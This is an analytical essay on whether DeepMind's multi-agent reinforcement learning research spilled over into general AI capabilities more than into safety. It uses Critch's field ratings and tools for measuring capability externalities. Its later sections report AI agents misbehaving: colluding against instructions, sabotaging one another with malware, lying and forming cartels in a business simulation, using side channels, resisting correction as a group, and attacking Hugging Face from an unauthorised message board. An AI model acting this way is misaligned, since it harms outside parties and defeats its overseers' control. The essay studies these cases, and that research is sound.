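# Capabilities spillover from DeepMind's multi-agent reinforcement learning research

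## The projects and the question

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, as partners, opponents or both. Between 2017 and 2023 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, did some of the best-known work in the field. Its researchers built agents that played a team shooter, then the strategy game StarCraft II, then a huge set of generated games in 3D worlds. Critics say this work did more for the general capabilities of AI agents than for safety. Whether they are right depends on what later systems reused from the projects, what other laboratories would have found anyway, and whether safety was ever among the reasons for the work.

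### Learning by playing

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the basic terms. The *agent* is the program that places the crosses. At each turn it observes the board and picks an empty square. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice. For a game this small, the policy could be a table with a row for every position and a probability for every free square. In DeepMind's projects the policy is a neural network, because a video game has too many possible screens to list in a table. The *reward* is a number the agent receives, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

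*Reinforcement learning* (RL) adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The agent plays thousands of games, most of them badly at first. The training program then makes the moves that came before wins a little more likely and the moves that came before losses a little less likely. Nobody shows the agent a correct move. The usual target is the expected sum of rewards over a game,

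$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes late rewards count for slightly less than early ones. The formula looks the same for a board game and a video game, but the difficulty is very different. A game of noughts and crosses ends after at most nine moves, so it is fairly easy to find the move that lost it. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, had to improve thousands of actions on the strength of one result at the end of a five-minute match.

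If the player of the noughts follows a fixed rule, this is ordinary single-agent RL. If that player is learning too, it is *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL). The standard formal model is a Markov game. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) describe this as $N$ agents sharing one world, each with its own observations, actions and reward, and each maximising its own discounted sum of rewards. What happens next depends on all the agents' actions. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that, for any single player, the other players are part of how the environment behaves. So when the others learn, the environment changes.

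*Self-play* is the easiest way to get a learning opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself.

### A curriculum that nobody wrote

If the crosses agent only ever plays a program that moves at random, it soon wins nearly every game and has little left to learn from that opponent. A random opponent seldom exploits a careless move, though, so a careful child might still beat the agent. If it plays a copy of itself instead, both sides at first win only by stumbling into three in a row, so both learn to complete a row that already holds two of their marks. Leaving an opponent's pair unblocked now risks losing the game, so both learn to block. Once both block, a single threat no longer wins, so they learn the fork, a move that makes two threats at once. Finally, they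 learn to defend against forks, after which every game is a draw and neither has more to learn. A real training run would be messier, but each skill would still become worth learning because the opponent had learnt the one before.

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a DeepMind manifesto, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. They illustrate the idea with Go. Someone who places black stones alone on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory, only has to line the edge and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board has kept people busy for millennia. Leibo and colleagues tie general intelligence to the ability to adapt to a wide range of environments, but designing those environments by hand is slow, a bottleneck known as the "problem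 problem". Opponents that learn keep supplying new problems. Multi-agent training therefore attracted Leibo and colleagues from the start because it might lead to more general intelligence.

Bansal and colleagues observe that opponents of about an agent's own strength also give it a task of the right difficulty, however weak or strong it is. They tested this on simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, in contests such as sumo and penalty kicks. Although the agents were rewarded mostly for winning, they learned to run, block, duck and tackle. In *Emergent Coordination through Competition*, Lever, Merel and colleagues (2019) saw a similar progression in simulated football, from random movement to chasing the ball and then to signs of cooperation.

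For about the first 10 to 15 per cent of a typical run, Bansal and colleagues had to reward their agents for basics such as standing and walking, because a humanoid that cannot stand will almost never win by accident. The challenges in self-play also do not always get harder. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock leads its copy to learn paper, which leads to scissors and then back to rock. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum chasing its own tail. The common remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. When Bansal and colleagues matched agents only with the latest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier against randomly chosen older versions.

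The training environment also matters. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) tests MAESTRO, a method that selects training environments for an agent, in LaserTag, a game of tag played in mazes. At first MAESTRO chose larger and larger mazes. After stronger opponents joined the population, it chose small, densely walled ones, where players meet sooner. A maze's usefulness for training had come to depend on the opponents in it.

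The task tends to get harder as the learner improves, but designers have to work to preserve this tendency, and much of DeepMind's research on populations and leagues was an attempt to do so.

### From population-based training to AdA

The projects in question, with their headline results, are these:

- November 2017, population-based training (PBT). Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained many networks at once and replaced weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, so that the training settings evolved too. The average score of one agent design on a set of 3D tasks rose from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance.
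- July 2018 (preprint) and May 2019 (in *Science*), Capture the Flag. Thirty agents learned a team game in the shooter Quake III Arena from the pixels on the screen. On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.
- January 2019, the first AlphaStar. The StarCraft II agent beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced. MaNa then won an exhibition match against a less-trained prototype that, like a human player, had to move a camera around the map.
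- October 2019, the final AlphaStar. With a camera view and limits on its rate of action, it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three of the game's races. A second announcement, also titled DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), put it above 99.8 per cent of active players.
- July 2021, XLand. Agents practised on generated games in generated 3D worlds, about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds by the count in DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). They then scored at least some reward in every held-out task that a human could solve.
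- January 2023, AdA (for "adaptive agent"). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand to more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. AdA worked out unfamiliar ones within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, with no further change to its network.

The range of tasks widened quickly. In 2018, Capture the Flag was the focus of an entire project. By 2021, a simplified version with coloured cubes for flags was just one of XLand's test tasks, and the agents played it without having encountered it in training. Performing a task that was absent from training, without further training, is called *zero-shot generalisation*.

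It is less clear how much of the sequence is about *multi-agent* learning. In most of the 2017 experiments, the networks did not play one another, and the population was a way of tuning them. Capture the Flag also drew teammates and opponents from the population, and *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) calls population-based multi-agent RL a foundation of AlphaStar. XLand kept both co-players and PBT. AdA's world still allowed for co-players, but its developers dropped PBT and instead credited the agent's adaptation to a vast and varied set of tasks, a large memory, and automatic selection of tasks at the edge of what the agent could do.

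Self-play also predates DeepMind. Researchers at IBM used it in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and OpenAI was pursuing it at the same time as DeepMind. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI's paper on hide-and-seek, places backgammon, Go, Dota 2, Capture the Flag and StarCraft in a single line of work. Anyone crediting or blaming DeepMind for a later agent has to separate its contribution from what other groups developed.

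### Two meanings of spillover

People who worry about the side effects of this research may have either of two things in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

*Spillover* is the use of a project's methods, results, tools or people in systems outside that project. AlphaStar's use of methods from Capture the Flag fits this definition, but the larger charge is that work on games contributed to general systems. DeepMind hoped it would, and suggested in its January 2019 announcement that AlphaStar's network design could help with translation, language modelling and images. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* was more cautious, warning that mastery of a video game would not necessarily carry over to other applications. AlphaStar also borrowed techniques from language modelling, as DeepMind said in October 2019, and its network contained a transformer, the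 design behind modern language models. PBT is harder to classify as spillover because Jaderberg and colleagues used it on machine translation and image generation in the same paper that introduced it, so it did not start as a game method and spread to other uses later.

A *capabilities externality* is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety. Unlike plain spillover, the term assumes that safety was a stated purpose of the work. If a team sets out to build more capable agents and succeeds, the gain is the intended result. One may still think the work unwise, but that is a different objection. Jaderberg and colleagues presented the Capture the Flag agents as a step towards "human-level intelligence", and DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described fast adaptation as a milestone on the way to general intelligence. Judging by those statements, "externality"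 fits both projects badly. AlphaStar is a more arguable case. In January 2019 DeepMind wrote that some of AlphaStar's training methods might prove useful in the study of "safe and robust AI", and in October it said that the techniques *will* help. But naming a safety benefit in an announcement does not show that safety was a purpose that shaped the research.

*Safety* here means lowering the chance that an AI system does harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or pursuing something its makers did not intend. *General capabilities* means competence across many ordinary tasks, as opposed to skill at one game. DeepMind meant something narrower when it called the XLand agents "generally capable". It counted the held-out XLand tasks in which an agent scored at all, and looked at the whole spread of the agent's scores so that a good average could not hide bad failures. This is a sensible measure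 of breadth within XLand, but an agent could get the top score on it without being able to add two numbers or translate a sentence.

One result can serve both safety and capabilities, and robustness is the obvious case. If the noughts and crosses agent always loses to one unusual opening, training that finds and repairs the flaw makes it more reliable and also makes it win more. AlphaStar's league did something similar on a large scale by including *exploiters*, agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind drew the link to safety through fields such as energy, where a system has to cope with rare and awkward situations. That link is reasonable for malfunctions but much weaker for the other parts of safety, since being hard to beat does not make an agent less dangerous if someone has given it a harmful goal.

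No study appears to have measured either effect directly, so the evidence is indirect. It includes the critics' arguments and the replies to them. It also includes the projects' own *ablations*, experiments that remove one component to see how much performance depends on it, which show which components mattered inside each game. Other researchers have looked for weaknesses in agents of this type, which tests the claim about robustness. Later systems sometimes have links to the projects, such as a cited method, a reused tool or a shared author, although an idea that two groups reached separately can look much like one that spread from one to the other. DeepMind's papers and announcements also state its purposes, which readers can compare with what it built.

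## The argument that the research helped capabilities more than safety

In 2020 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might contribute to *existential safety*, by which he means keeping AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction. He gave multi-agent RL 2 out of 10.

His reasons are a good starting point for arguing that DeepMind's projects did more for capabilities than for safety, but he did not make that argument himself. He was rating a whole field before XLand and AdA existed, and his table has no column for capabilities. Anyone applying his reasons to these particular projects has to add premises, and one of his premises partly weakens the argument.

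### Critch's ratings

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". They grew out of two years of work on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a report he wrote with David Krueger. It relates twenty-nine research directions to existential risk, according to CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations"* (2020). ARCHES repeatedly warns that research can itself do harm, and many of its directions are potentially "dual use", as *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* points out. Six of the ten areas in Critch's table, all scored out of 10, give an idea of where multi-agent RL stands:

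| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching systems what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability in conditions unlike training) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent RL | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
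| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning legible to people) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

*Helpfulness* depends on what people will probably do with the results, including people who don't care about existential safety. *Educational value* is what a safety-minded researcher would learn by working in the area. *Neglect* measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs, so a popular field can still count as neglected. The 2030 column is a forecast.

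Critch gave multi-agent RL a 2 because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines, which might endanger society. He thinks the work most likely to help is on cooperation between agents that train separately and compete with one another, since it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets in which people become collateral damage. But he also worries that machines that are good at cooperating could cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans", and that machines that cooperate better and faster than people might gradually replace them.

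AlphaStar is far from the research Critch hoped for. One-against-one StarCraft is zero-sum, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. Capture the Flag required teamwork, but teammates won or lost together, which removes most of the difficulty of getting rivals to agree.

A score of 2 does not mean that Critch thinks the field is harmful on balance. One reader complained that the table does not separate areas that do little from areas that could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Agent foundations, for example, scores 3, but the work could be "extremely helpful" if researchers aim it well, and others could also misuse it. Critch's view of multi-agent RL is partly similar, because the possible benefit and harm both come from the same research on cooperation.

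Critch gave lower scores, 1 each, to preference learning and robustness, which most people would call safety research. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, both then at DeepMind, co-wrote one of the papers he recommends on preference learning, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). So a field to which DeepMind's safety researchers contributed scores slightly lower on Critch's scale than AlphaStar's field. A critic who cites the 2 against AlphaStar should be ready to say the same, or worse, about much alignment research.

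Readers did not object much to the rating of multi-agent RL. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter on alignment research, explained the 2 by saying that the field involves no humans, so its main purpose seems to be deploying fleets of agents. This is a fair summary of Critch's view but an odd description of DeepMind's projects, since DeepMind did not train AlphaStar to deploy it in a fleet. Another commenter, making up scores "on the spot from intuitions", gave preference learning 8 where Critch had given 1, but gave multi-agent RL only 1, with 4 for educational value. Their agreement on a low score for multi-agent RL is weak evidence, because the commenter had just read Critch's reasons. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said that he would have ranked the areas differently, and found it striking that Critch placed computational social choice so far above multi-agent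 RL.

### From a low score to a charge against DeepMind

To get from Critch's rating to the claim that DeepMind's projects did more for capabilities than for safety, a critic needs something like four premises:

1. The methods are general, so what works in a game helps to build capable agents elsewhere.
2. Companies want such methods anyway, for commercial reasons.
3. The gain for safety is small.
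4. Getting the capabilities earlier does harm.

Critch argues that the research is in commercial demand and adds little to safety. Much of the claim that it applies generally comes from DeepMind's own researchers, who presented multi-agent training as a way to reach general intelligence. Critch also argues that faster progress is harmful, but he makes that argument about other fields.

### General methods and commercial demand

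Critch expected multi-agent RL to keep growing because of "its value as a source of curricula for learning algorithms". This is the autocurriculum idea, which is not specific to games. It is the closest his discussion comes to a claim about general capabilities.

An idea can apply widely even if the methods that made it work in StarCraft do not. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), by William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the multi-agent training that leading AI companies are now known to do. A model learns to work as a *subagent*, doing part of a job that another agent, the *orchestrator*, has divided up. This is multi-agent RL in the broad sense, but it has little in common with AlphaStar's league, where agents learned to beat one another, because a subagent learns to be useful to the orchestrator. Companies could have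 developed this training without reusing any of AlphaStar's method. For the first premise to count against DeepMind, a critic has to show that later work used a specific training method or tool from its research, or that a specific result changed what others tried. Even within DeepMind, a method may not carry over, as when AdA's developers dropped population-based training.

The evidence for commercial demand is better. Critch's neglect score for multi-agent RL falls from 5 in 2015 to 4 in 2020 and 0 in 2030, and he doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" as it grew. Anderson's 2026 account is consistent with the decline in neglect. He thinks the incentives to scale up multi-agent training are strong, and expects more of it, in more complex forms, as companies prepare agents for larger tasks.

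On the safety side, by contrast, Anderson finds almost no multi-agent tests in *system cards*, the documents in which companies report how they evaluated a model. The exceptions he names are some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a test called Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. He also thinks researchers are far from understanding how to balance cooperation, resistance to manipulation and obedience to people. A neglect score for 2026 would therefore have to be low for making groups of agents work and high for making them safe. Critch gave a single score for both, and his forecast looks much better for the first than for the second.

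Commercial demand also weakens the accusation. Critch argues that if companies were going to develop these methods anyway, one more safety-minded researcher in the field adds little. But in that case DeepMind's research also added little to capabilities, because somebody else would have produced the same ones soon afterwards. A critic can answer that DeepMind was itself a large part of the industry, or that its successes persuaded others to follow. Either might be true, but both are claims about *counterfactual acceleration* (how much earlier a capability arrived because of the work), which a neglect score doesn't measure.

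### How much safety gained

Critch's reason for giving multi-agent RL a 6 for educational value is one of the better replies to the charge. He thinks that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from how complex the behaviour of many interacting agents can be, and from people underestimating that complexity. Researchers who train such agents see for themselves how hard it is to make them behave well. ARCHES proposes a similar programme, which would put agents built with the leading methods of the day into social dilemmas, where each does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is, and classify the behaviour that emerges. On this view, researchers have to build interesting multi-agent systems before they can understand them.

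Recent events make this reply stronger than it was in 2020. Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. His clearest example is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. A test of any one of those agents would have shown an AI doing an innocent job. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction from people even when each agent accepts it.

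That is a good reason to study groups of agents, but it does not justify every study of them equally. DeepMind's headline results were flags captured, a rank on the StarCraft ladder, and scores on held-out tasks. These measure how well the agents play, and an agent's skill at StarCraft reveals little about whether it would help another agent deceive its operators. Anderson credits two works with anticipating the recent incidents, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, and both set out risks. Both may have drawn on lessons from the game projects, which would be a real educational benefit of the kind Critch had in mind, though very hard to trace.

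Defenders of the field can also argue that if AI systems are going to act for rival companies and governments, people will be safer when those systems can settle disputes. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment that shows what might happen if they can't. Several Claude agents shared a codebase, and each had slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. Better cooperation would have helped, but the agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

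Critch's worry about collusion remains, though. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented on his post that if individual systems are not reliably aligned with their users, it may be better for them to be bad at coordination. The value of cooperation research therefore depends on how well researchers have solved the problem of aligning individual systems. Neither AlphaStar nor the Capture the Flag agents faced much of a bargaining problem with their opponents, so the defense based on cooperation supports multi-agent RL more than it supports those two projects.

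How the field is defined also affects its score. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, was studying learning agents in social dilemmas and asked whether using voting rules to make such agents cooperate should count as computational social choice, which Critch scored 7. The same project could get a 2 or a 7 depending on how it is classified, which suggests that critics should judge projects individually.

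A third defence is that capable agents are safer because they make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick. This is partly true for accidents, but Anderson reports a case in which training agents to withstand others seems to have backfired. After Anthropic introduced training to make Claude resist adversarial agents, the model lied to competitors, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Because the two changes came together, the case does not isolate the effect of either. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an agent which is hard to exploit will also treat others well.

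Finally, a defender can say that DeepMind did not present these projects chiefly as safety work. That is a reply to the charge that DeepMind broke its promises, but not to the view that the world would have been better off without the research.

### Whether earlier is worse

Critch argues that progress in alignment research, the attempt to get AI systems to do what their users want, hastens the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties about their use. If so, the same should apply at least as strongly to research that directly makes agents more capable.

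In the comments under his post, however, Critch said that he was not advocating fear of robustness research on the grounds that it "shortens timelines", that is, brings powerful AI closer. He objected that such research has little direct value for humanity's long-term future. He was talking about robustness, but the distinction also matters for multi-agent RL. Work that achieves little is a poor use of a safety researcher's time, while work that speeds up something dangerous might be worth stopping. To support the charge against DeepMind, critics need to show that its research sped up something dangerous, or at least make a good case that the capability gain outweighed any safety gain.

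Christiano disagreed with Critch about how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose that a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, and that a company will release the system once its reliability reaches 5. It will do so in year five. If research adds two extra points of reliability, the company will release the system in year three instead, with the same reliability. This is roughly Critch's view, in which the research doesn't improve safety and society loses two years before the release.

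In Christiano's model, the company weighs several qualities together when deciding whether to release a system. Suppose it releases the system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. Without the extra research, it again releases in year five, with 5 points for each. With the research, it releases in year four, with 6 points for reliability and 4 for speed. Society has one year less before the release but gets a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is about right, though neither he nor Christiano offered data.

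Multi-agent training is a harder case than robustness because it can add to both skill and reliability. In Christiano's model, a method that mostly adds raw skill leads to an earlier release of a less reliable product. If the company in the example gained two extra points of speed instead of reliability, it would release in year four with 6 points of speed and only 4 of reliability. His model therefore supports DeepMind's case only to the extent that the projects improved reliability more than skill.

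Another reply to Critch was that companies may release poorly aligned systems if nothing better is available, and that governments can more easily demand better alignment once there are techniques that work. This is a reasonable defence of alignment research, but it is much less convincing for a StarCraft agent, unless the agent's training method produces something regulators can require.

### The Hugging Face incident

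An incident in July 2026 looks a lot like what Critch had worried about. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant each agent to work in isolation. Instead, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), carried out for METR, which evaluates AI systems.

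Many machines had cooperated quickly, against the rules of the people in charge, and harmed an outside company. But Critch had expected the danger to come from fleets that companies deploy on purpose. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes "completely separate agents" that formed large teams on their own. The incident therefore supports Critch's general worry about interacting machines better than his specific guess about how companies would use multi-agent RL.

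It is less clear how much the agents gained by working together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. But Anderson cites Anthropic results in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones when both groups processed the same amount of text. He suspects that coordination matters more in real attacks, where one agent's discovery can complete another's plan.

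Some sources do link the behaviour to multi-agent training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company trains some agents to communicate while they work on a shared task. While investigating the incident, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without communication tools had collaborated through side channels during training, and it believes this behaviour began as generalisation from the multi-agent training. Anderson adds that training models to serve as subagents may have made them too ready to defer to other agents. OpenAI has access to the training records, so its opinion deserves some weight, but it is not based on an experiment that removed the multi-agent training.

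*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a speculative post by a first-time contributor to an online forum, goes further. Some of the agents had risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group, which is strange behaviour for systems trained to collect reward. The post's explanation is that OpenAI rewarded groups of agents for their combined results. OpenAI had used rewards of this kind before, in the agents it trained for the team game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent cared about its own reward and how much about the team's average:

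$$r_i' = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the team's average, $\tau$ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1, and $r_i'$ is the reward it trains on. Imagine a team of five in which one agent gives up 1 point so that two others gain 1 point each. The average rises by 0.2. With $\tau = 0$ the sacrifice costs the agent a full point, and with $\tau = 1$ it earns 0.2, so training would encourage it. The break-even point is a team spirit of about 0.83.

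The arithmetic shows that group rewards could produce self-sacrifice, but not that OpenAI used them on the models in the incident. A commenter on the post raised the simpler possibility that a model that has learned to follow an orchestrator's instructions may also follow instructions it finds on a message board, even when they damage its own score. The records contain examples that fit each account.

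*Liquid Intelligence*, another forum post, doubts the multi-agent explanation. Its author ran a small test with a *public goods game*, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, and the older GPT-4.1-nano were almost equally willing to cooperate with copies of themselves. The post suggests instead that language models have no firm boundary between themselves and others, so an agent absorbs the plans it reads. The test is weak evidence against multi-agent training, partly because it is small and partly because an unreleased internal model, not Sol, drove most of the attack.

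None of these explanations connects the incident to DeepMind. OpenAI refers to multi-agent training in general terms, Anderson refers to subagents, and the post on group rewards refers to OpenAI's own earlier projects in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek. Even after proving that multi-agent training caused the whole incident, a critic would still have to show that leagues, population-based training or XLand influenced the training of the 2026 models.

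The unauthorised coordination may not require multi-agent training. Anderson also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but he would be more worried if the behaviour were a general strategy that models learn from ordinary RL on hard tasks. In that case, less research on multi-agent RL would not have prevented the incident, and might have left people with less practice at understanding it.

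## How spillover could be measured

Critch rated whole fields by judgement. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes something closer to a measurement, in which researchers who present a new safety method report its effects on both safety and general capabilities. Other researchers have since developed a statistical test that addresses the same concern. Both tools are meant for work that claims to improve safety, so they don't fit DeepMind's game projects well, and neither measures spillover in months.

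### A safety score beside a capabilities score

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with a chart that has general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. Model A is the researcher's starting point. Model B has the same general capabilities as A but scores higher on the safety metric. Model C scores higher on both, and its extra capability is the capabilities externality. If the researcher publishes only the safety metric, B and C both look like progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it, so they think C's overall effect on safety is unclear.

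Image recognition provides a real example. *Anomaly detection* means noticing inputs that look unlike the training data, and it tends to improve as image classifiers get more accurate. A method that only raises accuracy improves detection no more than this trend predicts, so it leaves the model no safer than it would have become by default. Other methods improve detection without much change in accuracy, which shows that safety-specific progress is possible.

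Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio", but calculating it literally would be a mistake. If a model scores 40 for safety and 80 for capabilities, and a new method adds 10 points to each, the ratio rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, even though this is the same kind of move as from A to C, which they say does not improve the balance. The ratio also depends on the scales, which are arbitrary. Reporting the two changes side by side avoids both problems.

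For the capabilities side, they recommend measuring things that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images, and reward in Atari games. The Atari example matters for DeepMind because it makes performance in games a sign of general capability. By this standard, DeepMind's headline results would all count as gains in capabilities and none would demonstrate a gain in safety, so the projects are capabilities research.

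Game scores alone don't show how widely later systems use a project's methods. A fairer test of league training would apply it to a range of unrelated tasks and compare the results with those of ordinary training, since skill at one game may not carry over to anything else.

One could also measure AlphaStar's position on the safety axis by its win rate against opponents trained specifically to beat it. If league training raised both this win rate and the ordinary one, AlphaStar would be a model C.

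### Whether safety research needs capable agents

Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities, such as reasoning, to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this. They think there are enough neglected safety problems to work on now, whereas capabilities already get plenty of attention. In their view, safety researchers can let the rest of the field make systems more capable and then study the results.

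The best reply comes from another part of the same paper, where Hendrycks and Mazeika urge researchers to build in safety early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Researchers who wait for companies to build groups of capable agents may get to study them only after the companies have made those decisions. That adds urgency to ARCHES's case for building such groups in order to study them.

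But this reply justifies building only the weakest system that shows the problem. To defend AlphaStar this way, someone would have to name a safety question that researchers could not have answered by studying a mediocre StarCraft agent.

### Filling in an X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the *X-Risk Sheet*, for researchers to complete and attach to their papers. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) includes a completed one. The paper is about RL from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an agent's behaviours and the agent learns to do what they prefer. Because people's expertise varies by subject, the program has to choose whom to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different specialities. When the program always asked the teacher with the most expertise, a simulated walking agent's average score rose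 from 259 to 890.

The sheet has eight questions on how the work affects existential risk, six on the balance between safety and capabilities, and a space for other remarks. Some of the answers, in paraphrase, were:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How should the work reduce existential risk? | It may help people give AI systems accurate goals, and may eventually help to automate alignment research. |
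| Are the results fragile? | The tasks are unrealistically simple, and some experimental settings are fairly arbitrary. |
| How might it speed up capabilities or risk? | Learning from feedback has already improved language models, and further progress may improve them again. |
| Does it advance ordinary capabilities tasks? | Not directly, since the paper mainly describes a problem. |
| Does it help with general goals such as planning or sequential decision-making? | It may, where the goal is hard to specify. |

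Daniels-Koch and Freedman argue that AI systems improve fastest at tasks that are easy to score, so better learning from feedback could keep hard-to-score work, such as alignment research, from falling behind. They expect the overall effect to be positive but are unsure, and they refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing case.

None of this measures spillover, however. The only numbers in the paper are rewards on simulated control tasks, which are more like Atari rewards than a safety metric. The sheet gets researchers to state their assumptions, but readers still have to decide whether to believe them. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) also included a sheet, but Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its co-authors, so it is weak evidence of wider adoption.

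AdA is the only one of DeepMind's projects that came out after the sheet. Parts of a sheet for Capture the Flag would be easy to complete today, because the list of general goals includes planning and sequential decision-making. The hard part would be explaining how the project improved safety *more than* it improved capabilities.

### The correlation test

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect general capability. If they do, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety scores go up, and advertise the result as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

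The test has three steps. Ren and colleagues first put benchmark scores in a table $B$, with a row for each of $m$ language models and a column for each of $b$ ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and medical questions. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

Next they reduced each row to one number. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If $v$ is the list of weights, model $i$'s capabilities score is

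$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{b}B_{ij}v_j.$$

Across twelve benchmarks and 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent the reverse order. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer:

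| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
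| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities, and the name of a research area was a poor guide to which ones did. Some older tests of "adversarial robustness" had high correlations, while tests using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, had negative ones. Anyone defending AlphaStar on the grounds of robustness therefore needs to specify the test.

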